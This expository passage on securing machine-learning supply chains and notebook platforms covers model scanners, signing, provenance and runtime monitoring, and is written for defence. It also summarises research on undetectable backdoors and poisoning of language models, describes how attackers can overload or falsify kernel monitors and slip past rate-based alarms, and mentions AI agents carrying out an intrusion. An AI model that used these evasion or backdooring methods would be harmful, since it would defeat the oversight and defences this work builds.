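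Scanners then examine the quarantined files and can reject any that contain known malware or import functions that a model has no reason to use. The team also needs a rule for scans that crash or time out, because a file without a verdict hasn't passed. Likewise, a missing badge on the hub doesn't mean a file has passed. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the file may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

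The team then loads the model on a virtual machine with no credentials, no company data and no route to the internal network. They give the model sample input and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it tries to contact. The team can reject a model that starts a command shell or reads SSH keys. The sample input is necessary because 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in spring 2026 did nothing harmful until somebody used them. The machine also needs the packages the model uses, because in another of their tests, five malicious models ran their code only after the researchers installed missing packages.

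The team then writes a record of origin that lists the publisher, the revision, the hashes, any signature, the models and datasets the component was built from, and the check results so far. Compiling this record can reveal new reasons to refuse the component, such as a signature that doesn't verify, a base model the company has already rejected, or a publisher nobody can identify.

Someone other than the analyst reads the record and decides whether to approve the component. They can reject a model that passed every technical check, for instance because its licence forbids commercial use. An approval covers one set of hashes, so a new revision needs a new request.

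Finally, an account that analysts can't use copies the files to the internal registry. It computes the hashes again and rejects any file that has changed since approval. The company's firewall should block direct downloads from the hub, because otherwise an analyst can skip the process with one line of code.

Packages and container images can go through the same process, with a trial installation instead of a test load, since installing a package can run its code. The reviewer can read a notebook's cells in a viewer that has no kernel.

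### How model scanners work

Most scanners are static, meaning they read a file without loading it. The simplest ones check every function that a pickle file imports against a list. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, has a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, has a short list of permitted functions and flags everything else. PickleScan uses both kinds of list. A forbidden list misses any dangerous function that its developers didn't think of, while a short permitted list flags many ordinary models.

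Both kinds of list judge a function by its name, which is often not enough. For example, Python's `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. It is used to assemble YOLO models, which recognise objects in images, but attackers can use it too, so all three scanners flag harmless YOLO models.

Qin and colleagues built DITTO to examine how a file uses a function. It follows the file's pickle instructions but records each sensitive import or call instead of running it. It then removes the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90 per cent on average. A language model uses the remaining steps to classify the file as only rebuilding a model or doing something else.

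Other tools load a model as a test and monitor what it does. One loading command can produce thousands of requests to the operating system, most of them from the machine-learning library, which makes the model's own actions hard to identify. Ali and Case's ModelShield distinguishes them from background activity by attaching a tag to each load and to every process and thread that the load starts. The median test takes 12.3 seconds, and one copy of ModelShield can check about 4,850 models a day.

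Hugging Face runs several scanners. The antivirus program ClamAV checks every file each time a publisher changes a repository, and Cisco supplies an updated version of the program. PickleScan checks pickle files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes Protect AI's Guardian, which looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. JFrog's scanner finds code that runs during loading, then tries to work out whether it is malicious. Hugging Face says this is meant to reduce false alarms, since code inside weights "is not always malicious".

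When a scanner finds something, the hub shows a warning and advises the owner to remove the file, so the person downloading it has to judge the warning. This is hard because, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, some models marked as dangerous are harmless and some malicious ones are not marked. JFrog, which sells a competing method, found a harmless test file marked "unsafe" even though its name indicated that any detection would be a false alarm.

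Qin and colleagues checked the labels more systematically. Of 8,859 pickle-based models with a Hugging Face result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 had no valid result. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" models by hand and found nothing malicious. About a third of the models with a result were labelled "caution", and people who see a warning that often will probably stop reading it.

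### PickleBall

A scanner checks a model file before it is loaded, and someone has to act on the result. A restricted loader, such as PyTorch's weights-only loader, blocks disallowed operations itself. PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, also does this, but it creates a separate list of allowed operations for each library instead of using one list for all.

It can do this because a model file has to fit the library that will load it. The library's source code defines a class for its models, and that definition shows most of what a file needs in order to rebuild one. PickleBall works through the code as follows:

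1. Put the library's model class on a list of classes to examine.
2. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, find the function that the method specifies. Allow files to import and call this function, and add the types of its inputs to the list.
3. If a class has no such method, allow files to import the class, and add its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the list.
4. Continue until every class on the list has been examined.

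PickleBall writes a policy for each library that lists what a file may import and what it may call. For the 16 libraries in the study, the policies allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write a policy, and has to repeat the work only when the library changes.

PickleBall's loader then replaces Python's own. If a file imports something outside the policy, the loader puts an empty stand-in in place of the function and continues. It raises an error only if the file or the finished model tries to use the stand-in. This lets models load even if they contain unneeded details from training, such as optimiser settings. The small pickle file that prints "Hello" would fail because it calls `print`, which no model class needs.

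The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models made with the 16 libraries, each with at least 100 downloads a month, and on 84 malicious models. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious models, and the researchers built the other two. PickleBall blocked all 84. It loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8 per cent), and these produced the same output on a test input as they did with the ordinary loader. PyTorch's weights-only loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 of the harmless models (62.3 per cent). PickleBall's checks added a median of less than half a millisecond per load.

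Most of the failures came from two YOLO libraries, where PickleBall loaded 19 of 63 models. These models sometimes refer to the same function by different names, and the policy recognises only one of them. For the other 14 libraries, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 models, or 96 per cent. It loaded 17 of 18 Flair models, while the weights-only loader loaded none. A team using one of these 14 libraries would notice few refusals, but a team using YOLO would be tempted to turn the protection off.

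PickleBall blocked all 84 supposedly malicious models, but Ali and Case found that one of them contains no attack, as did Qin and colleagues. The malicious files also call functions such as `eval` and `system`, which no sensible policy would allow, and their makers weren't trying to get past PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues concede that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, though they know of no case. They also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before their analysis software could read it, so an ordinary team can't yet simply switch PickleBall on.

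### How accurate the tools are

Kellas and colleagues published their test set, and Ali and Case later ran more tools on it. Two of these tools, ModelTracer and DynaHug, are research systems that monitor a model during a test load. ModelAudit is another static scanner.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models stopped (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Loader, one list per library | 84 | 51 |
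| PyTorch weights-only | Loader, one fixed list | 84 | 95 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Static | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Static | 75 | 16 |
| Fickling | Static | 2 | 252 |
| DynaHug | Test load | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Test load | 47 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Test load | 44 | 0 |

Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing any harm, so the misses are less serious than they look. ModelShield reports harmful behavior, whereas PickleBall blocks any call that the model doesn't need. PickleBall's rule is better for deciding which models to admit, because a model that runs unexplained code is suspect even if the code only prints a message.

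Fickling's score is harder to explain. Ali and Case report that it caught two of the 84 malicious models, but Qin and colleagues' figures imply that it caught 82 of 83 from the same collection. The two teams may have counted crashes differently or used different settings. A buyer who read only one of these papers would badly misjudge the tool, so a team should try a scanner on its own models before relying on it.

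Three of the four static scanners did worse on the 41 malicious models from spring 2026 than on the older test set. ModelScan caught 12 (29 per cent), PickleScan 23 and ModelAudit 38. Fickling caught 33, a far better result than Ali and Case had reported for it on the older set. The sample is biased against the scanners because ModelShield selected it and most of the files look like demonstrations of how to evade a scanner. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that people who study the common static scanners can get malicious files past them.

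A scanner can also fail to give a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners for the online marketplace eBay on 135 groups of artificial files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan gave a verdict for only 67 groups. All of those verdicts were correct, so its accuracy score was 100 per cent, even though it gave no verdict for 48 of the 70 malicious groups.

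ModelAudit gave a verdict on every group and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Rejecting whatever any of the three scanners flagged gave the same results. The harmless files used unusual ways of saving objects by design, so the false-alarm rate would be lower on ordinary models. Extra scanners are still useful as a backup for files that the main one can't read.

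### Why most alerts are false

The following example is invented. A company scans 10,000 models, of which 10 are malicious. Its scanner catches 90 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

- Malicious models flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Harmless models flagged: 9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5
- Total alerts: about 509

Only 9 of the 509 alerts, fewer than one in 50, are real, and the scanner misses one malicious model. Most alerts are false even though the scanner isn't especially bad, because harmless models outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1. Even a small error rate on harmless models produces far more alerts than the attacks do.

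Qin and colleagues measured such rates on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The next table applies their results to the same imaginary 10,000, and assumes that each scanner fails to read harmless and malicious files equally often:

| Scanner | Malicious caught | Harmless flagged | Alerts | Real ones | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 91.6% | 4.9% | 395 | 7 | 2,070 |
| PickleScan | 100% | 28.7% | 2,828 | 10 | 170 |
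| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 80 | 10 | 0 |

(The percentages cover only files that the scanner could read.)

DITTO does far better than the others, though its developers also built the test. Its results depend heavily on the language model behind it. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the usual DeepSeek model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with a small Gemini model it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms the researchers examined, the language model described the file as harmless and then labelled it malicious. DITTO takes about four seconds to scan a model, while the others take a quarter of a second or less, but the difference hardly matters in an admission process.

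ModelShield flagged none of 252 harmless models, but it could still raise false alarms in future. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 252, and it would raise about 120 false alarms in the imaginary 10,000.

In a real sample of 10,000 Hugging Face models, static scanners raised 565 alerts, but Ali and Case confirmed only eight models as malicious. The other 557 alerts were false, which is 5.6 per cent of the harmless models and very close to the invented figure. Most of what Ali and Case call malicious is demonstration code. Only about one in 82,000 of the Hugging Face models they tested contained real malware, so at this error rate the scanners would raise more than 4,500 false alarms for each model containing real malware.

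These numbers matter most to a hub, because it scans everything. If the insurance team requests 20 models a year, it can expect about one false alarm, and somebody can spend an afternoon investigating it or choose another model. A small team can therefore use a strict scanner that would raise too many false alarms for a hub. The danger is that, after several false alarms, the reviewer will dismiss a real one.

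### What a signature proves

Scanners look for signs of harm in a file, while a digital signature shows who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool for models in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including settings and Python code, then signs the list of hashes and saves the signature as a separate file distributed with the model.

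A publisher can sign with their own private key, but then has to keep it safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids the need to store a key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address or an automated build system. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The tool signs the list with the key, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The publisher can then discard the key.

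The recipient specifies which identity they expect the signer to have. Their software checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If everything matches, the recipient knows that somebody in control of that identity signed exactly these files, and roughly when.

Signing models would help against a stolen publishing token. A thief with the token could replace a model on Hugging Face but couldn't sign the replacement as its publisher without also taking over the publisher's Sigstore login. A team that required the publisher's signature would reject the replacement. Signing would help less against someone inside the publisher's build system, because the system would sign the altered model like any other.

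A valid signature doesn't show that a model is harmless. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed every file with their own email address, and the signatures would have been valid. A team that checked whether the signer was OpenAI would have rejected the files, but a team that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted them. An honest publisher can also sign a model without knowing that somebody tampered with its training data.

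### Provenance records and bills of materials

A provenance record describes how a file was made. For the insurance team's letter sorter, it would give the hash of the base model, the version of the training code, the dataset, the machine that ran the training and the hash of the result. The build system writes and signs the record so that a developer can't easily alter it afterwards. Someone who trusts the build system can see what went into the model and refuse one that came from an unapproved base. They can rarely check the record by retraining the model, because retraining costs too much and may not give exactly the same weights.

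A bill of materials is a list of everything a product contains. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common formats for software, can now also describe models and datasets. The list is most useful after a component is found to be unsafe. When attackers poisoned LiteLLM in March 2026, a company with up-to-date lists could have searched them for the two compromised versions instead of asking every team. The supplier usually writes the list, and a signature on it proves only that the supplier wrote it. If the supplier left out a dataset, the reader has no easy way to find out.

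Few people seem to use any of this yet. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025, and Hugging Face lists commit signing with GPG, an older signing tool, among its security features. But a signature protects only people who check it, and Nguyen and colleagues found no signature checks in any of the recurring ways that public code loads flagged models. Careful teams may avoid those models, so the result probably makes programmers in general look less careful than they are.

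Records of model ancestry are also incomplete. Of the flagged models, 22.2 per cent name a parent model on Hugging Face. Some of the rest have no parent, but the label alone doesn't show which ones. A parent's name is also much weaker evidence than a signed record, because the publisher types it in.

### What gets past every check

A model with a backdoor in its weights, like the letter sorter that misdirects any letter containing a certain phrase, can pass the whole admission process. Static scanners have nothing to flag, and a test load shows nothing unusual because a wrong label doesn't open a file or contact a server. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude altered weights from the threats PickleBall tries to stop. Protect AI's database has a category for backdoors, but Nguyen and colleagues describe it as covering hidden changes to a model's structure, which a scanner can look for in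 the file.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor that no practical amount of testing its answers will reveal. The proof shows what is possible, and real attackers may be less skilled. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a simple backdoor with only about 250 poisoned documents, making language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more text.

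A test load can also miss code that runs only on a certain input, on a certain date or on another operating system. Text can cause harm too, as the hidden instructions in GGUF chat templates showed. The scanner tests described here provide almost no evidence about that risk, because most of them used pickle files and Lan and colleagues excluded GGUF.

The team can still limit what a bad model can do. A model that sorts letters needs no internet access, cloud key or permission to pay a claim. If a person reviews a sample of its decisions each week, they will eventually notice a backdoor that misdirects many letters, but probably not one that the attacker uses only once.

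## Monitoring notebooks and platforms while they run

An intruder with a stolen token looks like a legitimate user at login, and a model that passed every check may still contain hidden code. Operators therefore have to monitor the platform while people use it. Several records can help, but each is incomplete, and an intruder may be able to change some of them.

### Where activity leaves a record

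| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins at the hub or proxy | Who logged in, when and from where | Whether the token was stolen | Administrators, or an intruder on the hub |
| Notebook server events | Servers starting and stopping | The code people run | Anyone who controls the program that writes them |
| Code sent to the kernel | The text of each cell | Terminal commands and the code inside packages | Often the user who wrote the cell |
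| Operating-system activity | Programs started and files opened | Work inside a single process | Anyone with root on the machine |
| Network traffic | Addresses, times and volumes | The content of encrypted messages | Administrators of the network monitor |
| Cloud API calls | Which identity requested what | Anything that stays on the machine | Anyone with rights over the cloud logs |
| Repository and registry changes | Who published which version | Files overwritten directly in storage | Administrators of the hub or registry |

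The last column matters most after a break-in. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an older case in which an attacker with stolen credentials turned off CloudTrail, Amazon's log of cloud API calls, and stole proprietary software during the same stage of the attack.

Lu and Kwong send login records, including failed attempts, to storage in a separate AWS account. The logging service can write to that storage but can't delete from it, so somebody who takes over a notebook machine can't erase the record of how they got in. Write permission may still let an attacker overwrite a file, so the storage should also keep earlier versions. An operator should investigate any machine that stops sending logs.

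JupyterHub can log structured events of its own, but according to JupyterHub's *Event logging and telemetry*, it records nothing until an operator configures a destination for them. The events cover actions on users' notebook servers, such as starting one. The documentation for an older version warns that JupyterHub logs only actions that it carried out itself and that succeeded. The log therefore has no entry when a server goes down because its machine failed, or when someone tries and fails to start a colleague's server. The same event system works with Jupyter's other server programs, and other software can receive the events and respond to them, so an operator can forward them to a central log.

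### Why notebooks are hard to monitor

Unfamiliar programs are routine on a notebook server, so an alert for each one would be useless. The code users run is also hard to record.

The browser sends each cell over a WebSocket, which is usually encrypted, so a network monitor can't read the code. Logging inside the kernel avoids the encryption, but the user controls the kernel. A cell can replace Python functions in its own process, including a logger's, so that later cells run without being recorded.

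Phuong Cao's 2024 paper *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* proposes two monitoring tools, one for the network and one inside the kernel. The network monitor would look for intruders posing as legitimate users, based on attacks recorded by honeypots at the edge of the network. The kernel tool would log users' commands, starting with the Python kernel. Cao suggests that a modified SSH server at NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, could guide its design. Cao wants both tools added to the main Jupyter project, whose logs mostly track usability and performance.

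Cao also warns that monitoring could slow scientific computing too much as traffic grows, and that attackers may work out the detection rules and avoid them. The number of alerts is another problem. A diagram in Cao's workshop slides shows 100,000 notices a day, more than one a second, beside a 400-gigabit network link. Cao did not measure the overhead or accuracy of the proposed tools.

### What a network monitor can read

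When Cao wrote the paper, the developers of Zeek, an open-source network monitor, had only started work on reading WebSocket traffic. Zeek now has a WebSocket log that records the time of each connection, both addresses and ports, the host name, the path requested, the browser or program the client claims to be, and the message format the two sides agreed on. The log does not include message content.

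The path alone can be useful. Marimo's unguarded terminal had its own path, so a connection to it from an unfamiliar address would have stood out in such a log, particularly if that address had never logged in.

Zeek can also pass every completed message to an operator-written script, which could extract the code of each cell. The script would first have to unpack Jupyter's messages, which come in two formats. According to Project Jupyter, a message is by default one block of structured text with any binary data attached. The newer format stores the parts of the message separately, after a table of their positions. The operator can identify which one a connection uses from the agreed format in Zeek's log.

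All this requires traffic that Zeek can read. On the San Diego centre's Satellite service, a monitor between the proxy and the compute node could read all the traffic, because it is plain HTTP. This would not be possible in Lu and Kwong's system, where traffic stays encrypted all the way to the container. Encrypting the internal network protects users from eavesdroppers but also prevents the operator's monitor from reading the traffic, so the operator has to record activity on the machine instead.

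Zeek can still identify client and server software on an encrypted connection by using JA4, a method that fingerprints how the software sets up the connection. If an analyst always uses a browser and her account then connects from a script, the fingerprint may change. This won't help if the intruder uses the same browser.

### Recording the code that users run

DataInquirer, the closest existing tool to Cao's kernel auditor, comes from research on how people work (Zhao, Gal and Krishnan, 2024, *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging*). It intercepts the message from the browser to the notebook server and saves the cell's code to disk before the kernel runs it, then saves the output or the error.

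Logging each cell before it runs is useful for security, although Zhao and colleagues didn't build DataInquirer for that. If an attacker's cell turns off the logging, the log already contains that cell. The log has to be copied off the machine immediately, because code running under the user's account may be able to delete a local file. DataInquirer also treats each notebook as having one user, so it couldn't show which colleague ran a cell in a shared kernel.

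A notebook cell can run hostile code that doesn't appear in its text, either by importing a package that contains it or by fetching commands from a website. Kernel logs are therefore most useful alongside a record of what the machine did.

Two research tools show that monitoring a notebook's cells needn't slow it down much. *ElasticNotebook* (2023) describes a system that moves a running notebook to another machine and keeps a history of the session. *FlowBook* (2026) describes a system for making notebooks reproducible, which saves a checkpoint of the notebook's state between cells. Neither tool monitors cells for security, and the reported slowdowns don't include sending the records to a remote log.

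### Recording what the machine does

Linux can run small monitoring programs inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, which is unrelated to a notebook's kernel. This technique, called eBPF, records when programs start, open files and make network connections, whatever language the user's code is in. By default, only administrators can load these monitoring programs, so an ordinary notebook user can't switch them off.

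In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of monitoring. On a 24-core machine, they opened 50,000 network connections, wrote 50,000 files and started a small program 50,000 times. They ran each test in two containers at once but monitored only one, as an operator might for a single exposed notebook.

They also tested complete systems that record how processes, files and connections affect one another. One of these, eAudit, lost no records. Four others, which assemble their records into a graph, lost 90 to 100 per cent of them in most tests.

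| Tool | What it records | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| ElasticNotebook | A history of the session's cells | 0.6% more running time (median), 2.21% at most |
| FlowBook | Checkpoints between cells | 26 milliseconds per cell and 4.8% more peak memory (medians) |
| eBPF on one container | New connections, files and processes | More CPU time: 0.69% (network), 7.89% (files), 0.45% (processes) |
| eAudit | 81 kinds of request to the operating system | More CPU time: 5.9% (network), 12% (files) |

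Overhead can be much higher than the medians. For one notebook in twenty, FlowBook raised peak memory by 57 per cent or more, which could stop a large model from fitting in memory. The eBPF file test recorded only file creation. A rule about reading credentials would probably add more overhead, because it has to check every file a process opens, and a training job may open millions.

The losses occurred in stress tests, and ordinary notebook work would rarely produce events so quickly. But if a monitor drops records under load, an attacker can start thousands of harmless processes to overload it and hide a harmful one.

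An intruder may also be able to falsify a record. When a program asks Linux to open a file, it often gives the location in memory of the file's name. The monitor reads the name there, and then Linux reads it again. If another part of the program changes the name between the two readings, the log shows the name of a harmless file while the program opens a secret one. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 kinds of request in one recent version of Linux take at least one such memory location. They recommend monitoring at the point where Linux runs its own security checks, because by then it has made its own copy of the name. A monitor there can also leave out operations that Linux refused, so that an investigator can later distinguish the files the intruder opened from those they only tried to open.

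### Which stages of an attack leave clear traces

Holeman, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Beyond Collection*, attacked 50 vulnerable Linux services in containers, using exploits from Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack tools. They then converted the logs into three common formats and looked for clear evidence of each stage:

| Stage | Attacks with clear evidence (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 13 |
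| Running commands | 38 |
| Connecting out to the attacker | 45 |
| All three stages | 10 |

The results were the same for all three formats, so the format matters less than what is recorded. All 13 visible entries were attacks on web services. The researchers found process records to be the most valuable source. A network monitor such as Zeek can't observe a process starting. The language model that helped with the analysis at first rated Zeek's coverage of that stage as complete, and the researchers had to correct it.

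The 90 per cent figure for outbound connections is high partly because Holeman and colleagues chose only exploits that could connect out. Their logs also contained no ordinary users' work, so the study can't show how many false alarms this evidence would cause. Entry may be even harder to recognise on a notebook server, where an intruder with a stolen token sends the same messages as the token's owner. Monitoring should therefore concentrate on what people do after they log in.

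### Twelve calls from eleven addresses

In the intrusion of 10 May 2026, which began at a Marimo notebook, the attacker used a stolen cloud credential to request an SSH key from Amazon's Secrets Manager. Clark counted 12 requests from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, so only one address made more than one request.

Suppose the company has an alarm that goes off after more than five requests in a minute. Whether it works depends on what it counts:

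| Requests counted per | Highest count | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 2 | No |
| Credential | 12 | Yes, at the sixth request |
| Secret | 12 | Yes, at the sixth request |

Lowering the limit for each address wouldn't help much. Even an alarm set to go off at two requests would flag only one of the 11 addresses, along with every ordinary program that makes two requests.

Counting per credential also produces false alarms. When a training job starts on 20 machines and each fetches the same database password, the log contains 20 requests from 20 addresses under one role. The company can prevent these false alarms by excluding addresses inside its own cloud network. The alarm would still have worked in May, when the requests came through Cloudflare, but it would miss an attacker who makes the requests from the notebook machine itself.

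An attacker can also spread requests over several credentials. Sysdig describes another intrusion in which the attacker moved through 19 AWS identities. With 12 identities, an attacker could have made each of the 12 requests from a different one, keeping the count per identity at one. The count per secret would still reach 12 if every request was for the same secret.

Some behavior deserves an alert the first time it happens, such as a request for an SSH key from a notebook's role that has never made one. AWS reports that GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, flagged stolen credentials in a cryptocurrency-mining campaign because they were used from an unusual network and location. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring, warns that it can be difficult to tell with confidence when someone is listing a company's storage and secrets. It suggests looking for requests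 to list secrets in several cloud regions within a short time, which few ordinary users have reason to make.

### Rules based on an attacker's purpose

Clark argues that detection rules should target what an attacker is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database. Rules that match a known order of commands fail when a language model writes new commands for every target. The argument also holds for human attackers, since anyone can rearrange a script.

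Elastic applied this idea to the July attack on Hugging Face and chose four kinds of behaviour to watch for. The first is a file-processing program starting a command shell or a download tool. The second is a process collecting credentials, and the third is somebody then using those credentials in an unusual way. The fourth is a recently created program contacting an unusual site, often after encoding data or splitting it into pieces.

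On a notebook server, ordinary work triggers most of these rules:

| Rule | Ordinary work that triggers it | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| A notebook process reads a credential file | Loading data from cloud storage | The same process also reads SSH keys or other programs' settings |
| The notebook server starts a command shell | Opening a terminal | The shell opens with no recent login |
| A new process downloads a program and runs it | Installing a package | The program comes from outside the company's package server |
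| A cloud credential appears on a new network | An analyst working while travelling | The credential belongs to a machine, which doesn't travel |
| A process compresses data and sends it out | Saving a trained model to storage | The destination isn't the company's own storage |

If the four people on the insurance team each connect to cloud storage 30 times a day, the simple version of the first rule could raise 120 alerts daily, and people would soon ignore it. The narrower version would have caught the May attacker, who searched other programs' settings as well as the AWS credentials file. An attacker who read only the AWS file would not trigger it, because the team's own software reads the same file.

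Decoy credentials produce few false alarms. The operator puts a realistic but useless cloud key in each notebook environment and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. No program needs the key, so an attempt almost always means that somebody has been searching for credentials. The decoy won't catch an attacker who recognises it or takes only genuine keys.

Elastic recommends adjusting noisy rules according to the machine's role and the program that started the process. For example, repeated package installations are normal on a machine that builds software. Elastic also advises keeping the credential and outbound-connection rules on even for approved tools, which is reasonable because an intruder who takes over an approved tool would otherwise avoid those rules.

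Elastic sells these rules and doesn't claim that they cover everything the agents tried. It replayed the July attack with mock data to demonstrate how its software groups related alerts. The replay shows that the software can connect the attack's stages, but it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. Elastic also lists signs that an attacker is an AI agent, such as repeating a step that has already worked or following a skilled exploit with a malformed command. It recommends using these signs to sort alerts and warns against blocking activity based on them alone. People using notebook servers routinely rerun cells and make typing errors, so the signs could also flag ordinary work.

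An internal registry makes monitoring easier. If notebooks are allowed to load outside components only from the registry, a direct download from a public hub is worth investigating. Without a registry, such downloads happen constantly, and an intruder's download of malware from a Hugging Face Space in April would have looked like any other.

### Regular audits

Monitoring records events, but some dangerous conditions cause no event for months. For example, a forgotten notebook server may be reachable from the internet with its login disabled until somebody finds it. Teams should check for such conditions on a schedule.

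A scan for exposed servers should run from outside the company's network, because a scan from inside can't show whether the firewall works. It should cover every address the company rents from cloud providers, including those that research teams set up themselves. The result holds only for the day of the scan. Attackers hit a decoy less than ten hours after the Marimo advisory, so a monthly scan can't replace requiring users to log in.

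The audit lists when and from where each access token was last used successfully. The team can revoke any unused for, say, three months. A token that its owner had forgotten but somebody used last week is more urgent, and the team should investigate the logs of that use before they expire. The team should also search public repositories and datasets for the company's tokens, since the agents in the July attack found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset.

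Teams should compare the permissions each role grants with the ones people have used. If the letter sorter's notebook has read one dataset all year and its role gives access to 40, the team can remove access to the other 39. An unused permission may still be needed for a yearly report or an emergency, so the owner should confirm each removal. This audit should include identities that a cloud provider created automatically, such as the service agent that XM Cyber's researchers reached from a "viewer" account on Vertex AI.

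JupyterLab extensions are easy to overlook because users often install them for convenience. An extension may run partly in the logged-in page and partly on the server. The team can compare each installed extension and its version with an approved list, and remove any that nobody maintains.

In the model registry, the audit checks that every entry has an approval or a recorded training run, and recomputes the file hashes. An entry with neither is more often a colleague's experiment from before the company kept such records than an attacker's model, but production servers shouldn't load it until somebody finds out which it is. If a hash has changed but the version number hasn't, somebody overwrote the files, and the team should treat this as an incident.

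### Finding what to rebuild after a compromise

Suppose a malicious package starts running in an insurance analyst's notebook at 14:00 on Tuesday, and the company discovers it on Thursday. Everything the notebook produced in between is suspect, so the investigation should start from Tuesday's installation, which the team can date from the process log. If the log doesn't go back far enough, the team has to assume the package was installed before the log begins.

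The investigators then list every place that the analyst's account and credentials could write to, and check the storage and registry logs for changes there. From each changed file they follow the records forward to the models and notebooks that used it:

| Item | What the records show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model version 7 | Saved on Monday, and its hash still matches | Keep it |
| Cleaned copy of the letters | The analyst's account rewrote it on Tuesday evening | Make it again from the original letters |
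| Model version 8 | Trained in the affected notebook on Wednesday | Retrain it on a clean machine |
| Model version 9 | A colleague fine-tuned version 8 on another machine | Retrain it from version 7 |
| Reporting notebook | The analyst's account saved it on Wednesday | Restore Monday's copy and review later changes |
| Model version 10 | Saved on Wednesday with no record of its inputs | Treat it as affected until somebody finds them |

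Version 9 needs retraining even though the malware never ran on the colleague's machine. The package could have altered version 8's weights, and fine-tuning may preserve part of the change.

The last row is easy to misread because a missing link doesn't show that a result had no inputs, even though it can look reassuring. *OpenAI4S* (2026) describes a system for running scientific analyses that connects each cell with its code, output, errors and the worker that ran it. The system follows data through supported functions for reading and writing files, so a file opened in another way leaves no link. It also infers which variables a cell uses from the source code, so its record of what the cell did is an estimate.

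DataInquirer can rebuild a notebook's earlier state by rerunning its logged cells in a new kernel. That would help show what version 8 was trained on, but it could also rerun the attacker's code, so the investigators should replay the log only on an isolated machine without real credentials.

The same records also limit how many keys the company has to replace, but only if the intruder couldn't have altered them.

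### Privacy and storage

A log of cells and their output can contain sensitive data as well as security information. If an analyst prints a customer's letter to check it, the letter goes into the log, and so does any password she types into a cell. The log needs at least as much protection as the data, because an intruder who reaches it may find material from every project in one place.

Such a log also shows how people work in the notebooks. Zhao and colleagues used theirs to find that experts worked faster than novices and wrote more concise code. An employer could use a security log in the same way to rank its staff. A company can discourage this by telling employees what it records, letting only investigators open the log, and recording who opens it.

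Recording less is often better. The names of programs and files, with the time and the user, are enough for most of the detection rules above. An operator could keep the full text of cells, without their output, only for notebooks that handle the most sensitive data. Cao wants researchers to share Jupyter logs so that others can develop detection tools, but writes that researchers first need to study how to anonymise the logs.

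Storage costs also favour selective logging. *LogSHIELD* (2024), a study of automated detection, collected 774 million records from 35 people over 90 days, which took up 1.6 terabytes. That is about half a gigabyte per person per day, so 100 people would produce roughly 18 terabytes a year. Notebook users may produce more or less, depending on what they run.

Teams can delete bulky process records after a few months and keep records of logins, cloud API calls and registry changes longer, since these take up far less space. Registry records should last at least as long as the models they describe are in use. Otherwise, a team that learns two years later that a base model was infected can't find out which of its own models came from it.

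### Who answers at the weekend

An alert helps only if someone can act on it in time. On 10 May, 3 minutes and 38 seconds passed between the attacker's first request for the SSH key and the first login with it. Few companies could have understood an alert and disabled the key that quickly, especially on a Sunday and when cloud logs can take several minutes to arrive. An alert on the earlier search for credentials would have given the company 62 minutes before the attacker used the cloud key. Detection on the notebook is therefore more useful than detection in the cloud, even though it causes more false alarms.

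The July attack on Hugging Face also ran through a weekend, and the agents kept their access until Monday. An automated attack can start at any hour, so a company whose notebooks hold valuable keys needs somebody on call or a monitoring service. A team of four can't cover every night and weekend, so it has to rely more on automatic responses.

An automatic response can suspend the notebook's cloud credential as soon as somebody tries the decoy key. The kernel keeps running, so an overnight training run that has already loaded its data may survive a false alarm. Stopping the kernel would interrupt the intruder more completely, but it would also end the run and erase the kernel's memory, which investigators may need. A small team can stop the kernel only for alerts a person has confirmed. It can also give notebooks fewer permissions from Friday evening to Monday morning, with exceptions for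 jobs scheduled in advance.
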